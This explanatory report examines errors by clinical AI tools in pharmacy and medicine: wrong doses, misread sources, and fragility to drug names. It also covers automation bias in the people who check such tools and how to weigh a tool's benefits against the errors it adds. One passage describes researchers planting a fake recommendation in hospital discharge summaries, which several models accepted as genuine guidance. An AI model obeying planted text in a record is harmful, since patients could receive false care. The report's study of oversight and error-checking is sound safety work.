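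Accuracy can also differ sharply between two closely related questions. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes a test of four tools on long-acting injectable antipsychotics, which asked how to start the drug and what to do after a missed dose. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT 40%, with most of the errors on missed doses. A tool that expressed equal confidence on both questions would mislead a pharmacist most about missed doses. The scores are rough, however. OpenEvidence got one answer wrong, which implies about 20 questions, and 19 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. To measure how well a tool's confidence matches its accuracy, a hospital would need to ask hundreds of questions and record the tool's confidence in each answer.

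### The Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and writes an answer with citations. The company says almost two-thirds of American physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and her colleagues tested it on specific questions about drug therapy. They had published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* by June 2026 (WHSLA, *Article of Interest*, 2026).

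UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two failures by OpenEvidence. The tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. WHSLA considers errors in how AI tools summarise their sources a largely overlooked problem. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools "in tandem with other resources".

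Failures like these show that a type of error exists, but a handful of chosen questions can't show how common it is. The failures also test the company's general case for its product. In a July announcement, OpenEvidence (2026) said physicians' trust rests on the principle that every answer is "sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature." The miscarriage answer could fully meet that description and still mislead a doctor, because the research was real but about something else.

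### How a checker meets the errors

A wrong value in a plausible sentence, like the heart drug's dose, shows no outward sign of error. Yasmin Karsan, a clinical safety officer, says in *AI in Pharmacy* that a fabricated dose "presents as a recommendation", whereas ordinary software tends to fail visibly by leaving a field blank or going offline. A pharmacist can catch the error by looking up the dose, but has to decide to do so. An answer of 2,500 mg for a 25 mg tablet would probably prompt a check, but an answer of 50 mg might not.

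It takes longer to discover that a tool has misread a source, because the link works and the journal is respectable. The pharmacist has to open the article and see which patients it studied. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, put 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence and got 4,979 citations, or about 33 per answer. At a minute each, checking one answer's references would take more than half an hour, while the Singapore pharmacists who verify inpatient orders have about half a minute per order.

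Invented sources are easier to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing. They remain a problem with general chatbots, and none of the five in the BMJ Open study produced a fully complete and accurate reference list for any prompt. Lotan and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed no fabricated references among OpenEvidence's 4,979, though they found attribution errors in three abstracts. They checked whether the references existed but did not establish whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims. Their result would not show a hospital that the tool's answers are sound, because the miscarriage answer could have passed the same check.

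Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice, because every sentence in the answer can be true. A tool might give the correct adult dose but leave out the reduction for a patient whose kidneys are failing. A pharmacist would catch this only by already knowing about the reduction. Some safety facts are also scarce in the text models learn from. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) compares what models know about a drug's uses with what they know about the conditions that rule it out, and gives examples of safety facts found only on the drug's official label.

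Any of these errors can also recur across thousands of cases. A pharmacist who misremembers a dose usually affects one patient, but a model that has learned the wrong dose may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about it. A study in JAMA, described in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, counted 703,265 clinicians using OpenEvidence in June 2026, with an average of 39.5 queries each, or nearly 28 million queries that month. If one in 100,000 concerned a particular dose and the tool got it wrong half the time, about 140 answers a month would give clinicians the wrong dose.

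Colleagues who consulted the same tool could then confirm one another's mistake. Many users would also struggle to notice it, since about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. The data came from OpenEvidence, which employs three of the study's authors. But when a tool repeats the same error, the developer can fix every later answer with a single correction.

### One drug, two names

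A model can also answer correctly about a drug under one name and wrongly under another. *Language models are surprisingly fragile to drug names in biomedical benchmarks* (Gallifant et al., 2024) introduced a test called RABBITS, which replaced brand names with generic ones in standard medical exam questions. For example, a question about Fosamax became a question about alendronate, while the patient and the right answer stayed the same. Anyone who knew the drug would answer both versions the same way, but the models often didn't.

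Developers have since replaced the models of 2024, but researchers have kept finding that models rely too heavily on names. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models do this when identifying the ingredients of Chinese medicines. *What's in a Name?* (2026) is about "morphological shortcuts", where a model infers something about a drug from the form of its name. Such inferences are often right because generic names contain standard endings. Drugs ending in "-olol", such as atenolol, are nearly all beta blockers, which slow the heart. But stanozolol is an anabolic steroid, and a model that relied on the ending would fluently describe it as a heart drug.

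Current models also use different names depending on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the names in models' answers to mental health questions. Among answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5% of those given to clinicians used its brand name, Zoloft, alone or with the generic name, compared with 35.3% of those given to people asking on their own behalf. These counts don't measure accuracy, but they suggest that a hospital that tests a tool only with clinicians' questions will learn little about the wording patients would see.

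This newer work doesn't show whether the latest models would still fail when brand and generic names are swapped. A hospital can find out with little effort by asking its tool the same 200 questions with each type of name and counting the answers that change. The result would matter in daily use, because the pharmacy records Karsan describes routinely mix brand and generic names.

### Looking answers up

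The most common remedy is retrieval. Before the model writes anything, the software searches a collection of documents, copies the most relevant passages into the model's instructions and has it answer from those. The model that Liu's team tested made far fewer false statements when it had the official package inserts to work from, but it still made them for nearly 5% of the prescriptions.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the search. The software usually converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by cosine similarity, a score that is close to 1 when two texts are about the same thing. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* points out that this score measures overlap of topic and ignores the quality and date of the evidence. It gives the example of stents, which are used to open blocked heart arteries. After a large trial called COURAGE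 challenged their use for stable angina, older papers favouring stents still outnumbered the newer ones, so a search by similarity would have returned mostly older papers. The article also cites a study in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted one another. A search by topic could equally return a study that tested the right drug, but in patients unlike the one the question is about.

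Pharmacies can avoid some of these errors by restricting the search to one authoritative document per drug. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* tests this by sending questions to the drug's label, and gives examples of answers that this corrects. The label still has to contain the answer. The paper counts a fact as "named" if the text uses the disease's own name or a synonym, "family only" if it gives just a broader term, and "silent" if it gives neither. If a label warns against use in "heart disease" and the patient's record lists a particular valve disorder, the model has to recognize that the disorder is a heart disease. If the label is silent, the model may answer from its training just as fluently.

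Comparisons of retrieval tools with general models have had mixed results. OpenEvidence did better than ChatGPT on the injectable antipsychotics. It also did better on 30 questions that drug-information pharmacists had already answered, scoring 17.82 out of 25 to ChatGPT's 15.72, according to Pharmacy Times. Both scored below the pharmacists. But a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found general models ahead on all three of its tests, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% on 500 licensing-exam questions, and OpenEvidence scored 89.6%. On 500 items that measured agreement with expert clinicians, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6.

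TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reports that OpenEvidence objected that the authors had a conflict of interest and had neglected data contamination, the possibility that the test questions were in the models' training data. Contamination is a reasonable concern with a widely used exam, but it explains much less about the third test, in which 12 clinicians compared answers to 100 real clinical queries without knowing which tool had written them, and again preferred the general models. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes later research with the opposite result for doses, in which Doximity, which sells AI to clinicians, found that its own dose-checking tool outperformed general models. A vendor's comparison of its product with its rivals needs independent repetition. On present evidence, retrieval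 seems most useful where one document holds a precise answer, and a hospital shouldn't assume a specialised tool is safer for everything else.

### Showing uncertainty and declining to answer

A tool can display its confidence beside each answer so that pharmacists know which answers to check more carefully. This works only if the confidence is calibrated and varies with the difficulty of the question, and only if pharmacists respond to it sensibly. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade, launched in July 2026, instead grades each cited paper from A to D for its quality, certainty and relevance. The company describes this as grading "the Evidence, Not the Answers", and argues that an answer is as trustworthy as the evidence beneath it. That is partly right, since an accurate summary of weak research is still a weak basis for treatment, but the model can still misstate the conclusion of a rigorous review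 that earns an A.

Declining to answer is a stronger safeguard, because a reader can't act on an answer that never appears. It helped Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC make fewer errors than a larger model. But a tool that declines also withholds some correct answers, and how many depends on how well it separates them from wrong ones. If the hypothetical tool in the table declined whenever its confidence was below 90%, it would withhold 135 wrong answers and 265 right ones, 400 in all. Pharmacists would have to do 265 lookups that the tool could have spared them. Another 90 wrong answers would still get through, all marked with 95% confidence.

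Raising the threshold enough to remove those 90 errors would also remove the 510 right answers with the same confidence rating. Abstention is therefore least effective against errors that can't be detected from the model's own confidence. MEDIC partly avoids this problem because it uses its catalogue of medicines, not the language model's confidence, to decide when to withhold a suggestion.

### A second model as checker

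Some developers have a second model review the first one's answer. Suppose the first model gets 50 doses wrong in 1,000, and the second misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, about five wrong doses get past the review. But if half of the 50 errors come from something that misleads both models, the second will miss all 25 of those and two or three of the other 25, leaving about 28 wrong doses.

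Different AI models are likely to share some mistakes because developers train them on much of the same public text. A wrong dose that many websites have copied can end up in all of them. Developers also tune their models for similar tests and with ratings from people who have similar preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that using one language model to grade another can strengthen the reward for confident guessing, so a checking model may add to the problem. Buying the checking model from a different company removes only some of these causes.

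Two models can also make the same error because they read the same false document. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies* describes a test in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York inserted one fake recommendation into real hospital discharge summaries and gave the summaries to nine leading models. Several treated the fake as genuine medical guidance. If a hospital had used one of those models to check another, the checker could have approved the fake recommendation because it appeared in the patient's record.

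A second model is more useful if it makes an independent check, reaching its own judgement from the source material without seeing the first answer. It should also have different material to work from. Suppose someone had mistakenly entered high blood pressure in the record of the woman with the rash. Two models that read her problem list would both accept the order for hydralazine. A simple rule that looked up her last three blood pressure readings, and found them normal, would be more likely to stop it.

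## Do people catch the errors when they check AI output?

A person checking an AI tool's output can fail in two ways. They can act on a wrong output, which researchers call a commission error. For example, a pharmacist might cancel a patient's hydralazine because the drug-name tool flagged it by mistake. They can also miss a problem the tool didn't flag, which is an omission error. A pharmacist might release hydralazine to the woman with the rash because the tool raised no alert. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent, because a pharmacist can look up a wrong alert but has no reason to check when no alert appears.

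### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both kinds of error with 120 Australian medical students in their final two years. Each student prescribed a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients in a simulated ordering system. Every list included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for the patient. The software flagged that medicine for three patients. For another three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew it wasn't checking. For the last three, it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one instead.

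| Alerts | Missed the unsafe medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. Each alert also linked to a standard drug reference built into the system. Longer lists and interruptions made no significant difference, so a heavy workload doesn't seem to explain the result.

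The students had little experience and weren't treating real patients. Each wrong alert also flagged a safe medicine while missing the unsafe one, so the false alarm may have distracted students from the real danger, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two faults. Correct alerts helped a great deal. If students miss 8.3% of the unsafe medicines a tool flags and 77.8% of those it doesn't, they will miss fewer than the 49.1% they missed unaided as long as the tool flags more than about 41% of them. Even a mediocre tool would then reduce the number of unsafe medicines prescribed, though false alarms would keep some safe ones from patients. This assumes that students would trust a better tool no more than they trusted this one. If they trusted it more, they would probably miss more of the errors it left.

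### Pharmacists comparing pills

Pharmacists were harder to mislead in a randomised trial of the product check. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 American pharmacists to accept or reject filled bottles by comparing a photograph of each with a reference picture. Each pharmacist made 100 comparisons alone and 100 with AI advice, in random order. Half saw only whether the AI had matched the pill's visible features, while the other half also saw a histogram of the model's predicted probabilities. The model was more than 98% accurate, but the researchers chose cases on which it was 79% accurate so that pharmacists would see enough errors.

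| Fill and AI advice (cases per 100) | Correct decisions alone | With match marks | With marks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fill, advice to reject (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong fill, advice to accept (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right fill, advice to accept (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right fill, advice to reject (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The paper concludes from very little data that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from bad advice to approve a wrong fill. Only two cases involved such advice, and 15 pharmacists in each group saw them, giving 30 decisions per group. One group made 25 correct decisions (83.3%) and the other made 23 (76.7%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

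The result is stronger for all wrong fills combined. Pharmacists caught about 95% of them with the histogram, 91% with the match marks alone and 81% without AI. They checked a different set of pictures when working without AI, so some of the improvement with AI could be due to the pictures.

The histogram also led pharmacists to reject more correct fills. When the AI rightly advised accepting a fill, they rejected it 5.9% of the time with the histogram and 0.8% without it. In a pharmacy that filled 1,000 prescriptions a day, almost all correctly, this would mean about 50 extra rechecks a day. The histogram may therefore have worked partly by making pharmacists more suspicious in general, rather than by showing them when the AI was wrong.

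Lester's pharmacists probably did better than Lyell's students partly because the evidence was in front of them. They could compare two pictures in five to nine seconds, while the students had to open a reference and read it.

### Doctors given flawed advice

Advice from a language model can be harder to check, because a doctor may have to reason through the whole case again to find the mistake. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of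 the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers who didn't know which advice each doctor had received scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with altered advice, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

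In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experienced people catch more AI errors than inexperienced people do, but they still miss many. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

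Another mammography experiment measured omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% alone and 39% with AI. *Automation bias in action* (2026), the abstract reporting the experiment, recommends accounting for this when setting the threshold at which the software marks a case.

In both experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a tool in clinical use should be. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI missed cancers in 14 of the 60 cases in the British test set. The results show that a wrong suggestion or a missing mark can mislead radiologists, but they don't measure how often this happens in a clinic. AI errors are much rarer there, which could make radiologists either less suspicious of the software or more justified in trusting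 it.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

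When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

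A hospital may buy an AI tool for knowledge its pharmacists lack, but that is where they will be least able to judge the tool's advice. They are better placed to correct errors about things the tool has no information on, such as what the patient said that morning.

Later work has questioned how far the 2024 result applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned whether their answers were right. The typical participant did 30 trials in one session without finding out when the AI had been wrong.

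When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.3, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). No experiment in the set varied feedback on its own, so other differences between the studies could explain this. Pharmacists at work may also seldom learn which of the tool's answers were wrong, so the usual experiment, which gives no feedback, may be realistic in that respect.

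The newest analysis, which covers generative AI, supports the original pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human audits of their work were small, so the data may contain errors.

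In a trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. They scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. If doctors can't tell when a model is right, they will reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

These results mean that adding a human check doesn't automatically make a tool safer, but they don't mean that a hospital should remove the pharmacist. The scores in such experiments usually count every mistake equally, whereas a hospital may reasonably accept a few more minor errors in return for a person who stops a lethal dose.

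### What happens to skill

Checkers need their own skill to find what a tool missed, and regular use of the tool might weaken that skill. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which this software raised the share of examinations where doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this benefit.

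In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the AI software in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it and the three months after. The study covered 1,443 of these examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, on Sánchez's figures).

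After AI was introduced, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist, so doctors are less likely to have kept the software for patients with more adenomas. But the main comparison is still between two periods, which may have differed in patients, season or staff workload. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts. The doctors might simply have paid less attention when the software was off, which a hospital could correct more easily than a real loss of ability. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed and that deskilling has no established solution.

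Training with AI could have the opposite effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with the software to doctors who had learned without it. Those trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors, so individual talent could easily account for the difference. Beginners may learn what an adenoma looks like from the software's marks, while experienced doctors have less to learn from them and may come to wait for them.

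A hospital pharmacy could test this by having pharmacists review a set of past orders before the tool arrives, and a similar set six months later, again without the tool. Sánchez proposes regular audits of this kind but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how large a change should cause concern.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software. Others required that a person be free to overrule the software, and the strictest called for "meaningful" oversight.

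Green first argues that people can't reliably do what the rules expect. A token signature is enough to get around a ban on solely automated decisions. Letting people overrule recommendations doesn't help if they overrule the ones they should follow, and American judges have often detained defendants despite advice to release them. Explanations, which many policies treat as part of meaningful oversight, can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

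Green argues that the rules do harm by making a poor tool look acceptable. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing, despite its own concerns about errors and bias, because judges would keep their discretion. Green says the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to show to judges at all. Such rules also move blame from the managers who chose the tool to the staff who use it.

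A hospital committee that would never let software approve medication orders by itself might buy it after adding a rule that a pharmacist makes the final decision. If nobody has measured how many of the software's errors pharmacists catch, the committee has accepted it because of an untested safeguard.

Defenders of human checks can reply that Green's evidence comes largely from tasks where checking is unusually hard. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime the way a pharmacist can check the imprint on a pill. Green also cites a counterexample, in which American child-welfare staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. The junior pharmacists in Liu's study also dismissed most of their model's false alarms.

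Breast screening provides stronger evidence. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported mammogram reading or standard double reading by radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the extra detections didn't come with more missed cancers. The trial tested one system in one national programme, as Sánchez notes, but it involved real patients and a normal rate of disease. Sánchez suggests that such checks work because the software marks a place a radiologist can quickly inspect, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

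Other researchers have tried to identify what makes a check work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as signal detection, a psychological account of how people tell a meaningful cue from noise. On this view, a pharmacist checking AI output gathers evidence of an error until there is enough to justify stepping in. A badly designed screen, too little time, poor training or low motivation can prevent this, and a hospital can address each of these. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) counts badly designed work as a failure of oversight in itself. It warns that people who supervise very accurate systems may feel useless because they have so little to correct.

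The reply rebuts the general claim that people can't oversee software, but a hospital still has to show that its own staff can oversee a particular tool. Two frameworks that list the conditions for good oversight don't prove that a hospital has met them. Green doesn't want to abolish human checks, but would require a government agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works before using the tool, and to get the public's approval. A hospital could adopt the first requirement without much difficulty by testing its pharmacists with the tool before relying on them to correct it.

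### The user, a colleague or an auditor

The person using the tool is usually best placed to stop an error before it causes harm. A ward pharmacist, for example, can ask the doctor or the patient what a hydralazine prescription is for. But the user has normally already seen the AI's answer and has other work waiting.

Users also see cases one at a time, so they can miss a serious fault in the tool. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone outside the company evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who received a few alerts each week could not have worked out these rates.

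A second professional brings a fresh view, but this takes up another person's time, and the view is less independent if the second person knows what the first decided. In an experiment cited by Sánchez, doctors who received wrong advice made similarly inaccurate diagnoses whether they were told it came from an AI or from a human expert. A colleague's approval may therefore influence the second checker much as the AI's advice influenced the first. Each checker may also assume that the other has looked carefully.

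An auditor who reviews a random sample can estimate how often errors get through, which neither of the others can easily do. If the auditor finds no errors in n outputs, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 approved orders therefore suggests a rate below 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the auditor would need a clean sample of 3,000, which would take 100 hours to review at two minutes an order.

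Audits usually come too late to help the patients whose orders were wrong, and a small sample may contain no example of a rare but deadly mistake. The hospital is more likely to find such mistakes if it samples more heavily from high-risk drugs and from orders that the tool didn't flag. The auditor could also count how often staff overrule the tool. Sánchez proposes studying this figure but warns that it is hard to interpret, because pharmacists who never overrule a tool may be careless or have a very good tool.

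An engineering firm has the same choices. The engineer who used the software knows the site, a colleague can recalculate parts of the design, and an auditor can review a sample of finished projects. A firm produces far fewer designs than a hospital produces orders, so an audit will take longer to reveal a pattern of errors, and the colleague's recalculation matters more.

### Designing a better check

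Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer should help them catch errors, because they then have an opinion to compare with it. An engineer might calculate a pipe's diameter before opening the AI's drawing. If the engineer gets 200 millimetres and the drawing shows 300, the disagreement is hard to overlook.

The evidence for having reviewers make an initial decision before they see the AI's advice is direct but mixed. Lester and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who worked this way agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so reviewers may reject good advice as well as bad. Deciding first also takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save, which makes it more suitable for dangerous drugs and critical dimensions than for every output.

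A related approach is to give people the AI's explanation without its recommendation. In another study that Lester and colleagues cite, some people saw the recommendation and explanation before deciding, some saw both afterwards, and some saw only the explanation beforehand. All three groups made more accurate decisions, but only the group that saw the explanation alone also learned more about the task.

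Checking against the source gives a person evidence that doesn't depend on the AI. It works only if people do it, and telling Lyell's students to check wasn't enough. Lyell and colleagues also describe earlier research in which some people accepted wrong advice after looking at all the information needed to reject it. A better design would put the source beside the claim, as Lester's pictures did. For hydralazine, the screen could show the approved uses from the package insert next to the patient's diagnoses and latest blood pressure. That should make checking faster and harder to skip, though Lester's trial didn't compare ways of presenting the source. An explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute for the source because it may contain the same mistake as the answer.

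A randomised trial supports case-by-case warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured traffic light generated by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The other models were not particularly likely to make the errors that the researchers had inserted. The warnings would probably be less reliable for natural errors, because several models can make the same one.

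In a blind double check, a second person reviews the case without knowing the AI's answer or the first person's decision. In Lester and colleagues' results, pharmacists with the match marks let through 23% of the wrong fills that the AI approved, and pharmacists working alone let through 19% of wrong fills. If the two checks were independent, only about 4% would pass both (0.233 × 0.188). The real figure would be higher, because both pharmacists are likely to miss the error when two pills look almost identical. None of these trials compared blind double checks with open ones, so the case for blinding rests on this reasoning and on the evidence that people follow advice.

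A hospital could measure directly how well its pharmacists catch errors by adding fictional orders with known mistakes to their queue, with a safeguard that stops those orders from reaching a ward. Suppose the pharmacists catch 80 of 100 planted errors, and 40 real errors in the same period. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and about ten got through. Hospitals could also use this estimate to tell whether a fall in near misses means that fewer errors were made or that fewer were caught, which was unclear from Amazon Pharmacy's figures.

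Pharmacists could also learn from the planted errors if the hospital told them afterwards which ones they had missed. Berger and colleagues' findings on feedback give this some indirect support but don't prove that it would work in a pharmacy. If staff can recognise the fictional orders, or there are too many of them, the measured catch rate will be higher than the real one.

Limits on cases per hour are meant to give reviewers enough time and keep them attentive. Lester and colleagues point out that people find it hard to stay alert during long, repetitive tasks. A pharmacist who is behind schedule also has a reason to accept the AI's answer. The evidence for any particular limit is weak. Interruptions and longer lists didn't increase automation bias among the students in Lyell's study, and none of the trials described here tested a cap on workload.

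A limit could also be expensive. The Singapore pharmacists who verify inpatient orders have about 24 seconds for each. If a proper check took 90 seconds, they would need nearly four times as many hours. A hospital that can't provide those hours could keep the 90-second check for the riskiest orders, but it would then have to decide which orders could safely get less attention.

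## How can a tool's benefit be weighed against the errors it adds?

A hospital can weigh a tool's benefits against its errors by counting the mistakes that reach patients with the tool and without it. In a hypothetical pharmacy that receives 10,000 orders, 10 name the wrong drug. This rate of one in a thousand is the minimum that Galanter and colleagues gave for wrong-drug errors. The other inputs below are illustrative, and a hospital would need to replace them with its own measurements.

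### A tool that only checks

Suppose pharmacists working alone catch 80% of the mismatches, so 2 of the 10 get through. The pharmacy then installs the drug-name tool, which flags 9 of the 10 mismatches. It also flags 2% of the 9,990 correct orders, or about 200. Of its roughly 209 alerts, 9 are right, a positive predictive value of about 4.3%.

Pharmacists act on 95% of the true alerts, so an average of 0.45 flagged mismatches get through. Automation bias also makes them read unflagged orders less carefully. If they now catch only 60% of unflagged mismatches, the one the tool missed adds another 0.40. The total is 0.85, compared with 2 without the tool. Over a million orders, that would be 85 errors instead of 200.

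In general, if there are m mismatches, the tool flags a share s of them, pharmacists act on a share a of the true alerts and catch a share v of unflagged mismatches, the number that get through is

m × [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − v)]

With these inputs, the tool is clearly worth having if errors are all that count.

### The same tool as a writer

Now suppose the pharmacy also lets the tool write order entries, and 1 in 1,000 of them is wrong. Over 10,000 entries, that adds 10 errors. If pharmacists catch 80% of these, 2 reach patients.

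| Arrangement | Original mismatches reaching patients | New errors reaching patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tool checks | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Tool checks and writes | 0.85 | 2.00 | 2.85 |

The pharmacy is now worse off than it was without the tool. The checking function prevents 1.15 errors per 10,000 orders, and each wrong entry the tool writes has a 20% chance of getting through, so the tool breaks even at 5.75 wrong entries per 10,000 (1.15 / 0.2), or 99.94% accuracy. Even 99.9% accuracy would leave patients less safe than having no tool.

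This somewhat understates the tool's benefit, because some of the original 10 mismatches may have come from people typing or picking names, which a tool that writes the entries could prevent. If it prevented half of them, the break-even rate would rise to about 7.9 per 10,000. To prove that a tool meets the original rate, an auditor using the 3/n rule would need a sample of about 5,200 entries with no mismatches.

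### Which inputs matter most

The table below varies one input at a time. The last column gives the rate of wrong entries at which the tool's writing would cancel the benefit of its checking.

| Change | Errors without the tool | Errors when the tool only checks | Break-even rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.85 | 5.75 |
| Tool flags 7 mismatches, not 9 | 2 | 1.55 | 2.25 |
| Pharmacists act on 80% of true alerts, not 95% | 2 | 2.20 | None |
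| They catch 30% of unflagged mismatches, not 60% | 2 | 1.15 | 4.25 |
| They catch 90% of mismatches when alone, not 80% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| They catch 60% of wrong entries, not 80% | 2 | 0.85 | 2.9 |
| There are 20 mismatches, not 10 | 4 | 1.70 | 11.5 |

Lower vigilance does little damage here because the tool leaves only one mismatch unflagged. Even if pharmacists stopped reading unflagged orders altogether, only 1.45 errors would get through. Lower vigilance would do much more damage with a tool that left more mismatches unflagged.

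How pharmacists respond to alerts matters more. The checking tool makes things worse if they act on fewer than about 82% of the true alerts. With 22 false alarms for each real error, they might well start dismissing alerts unread, so the false alarm rate could decide whether the tool helps, even though it doesn't appear in the formula.

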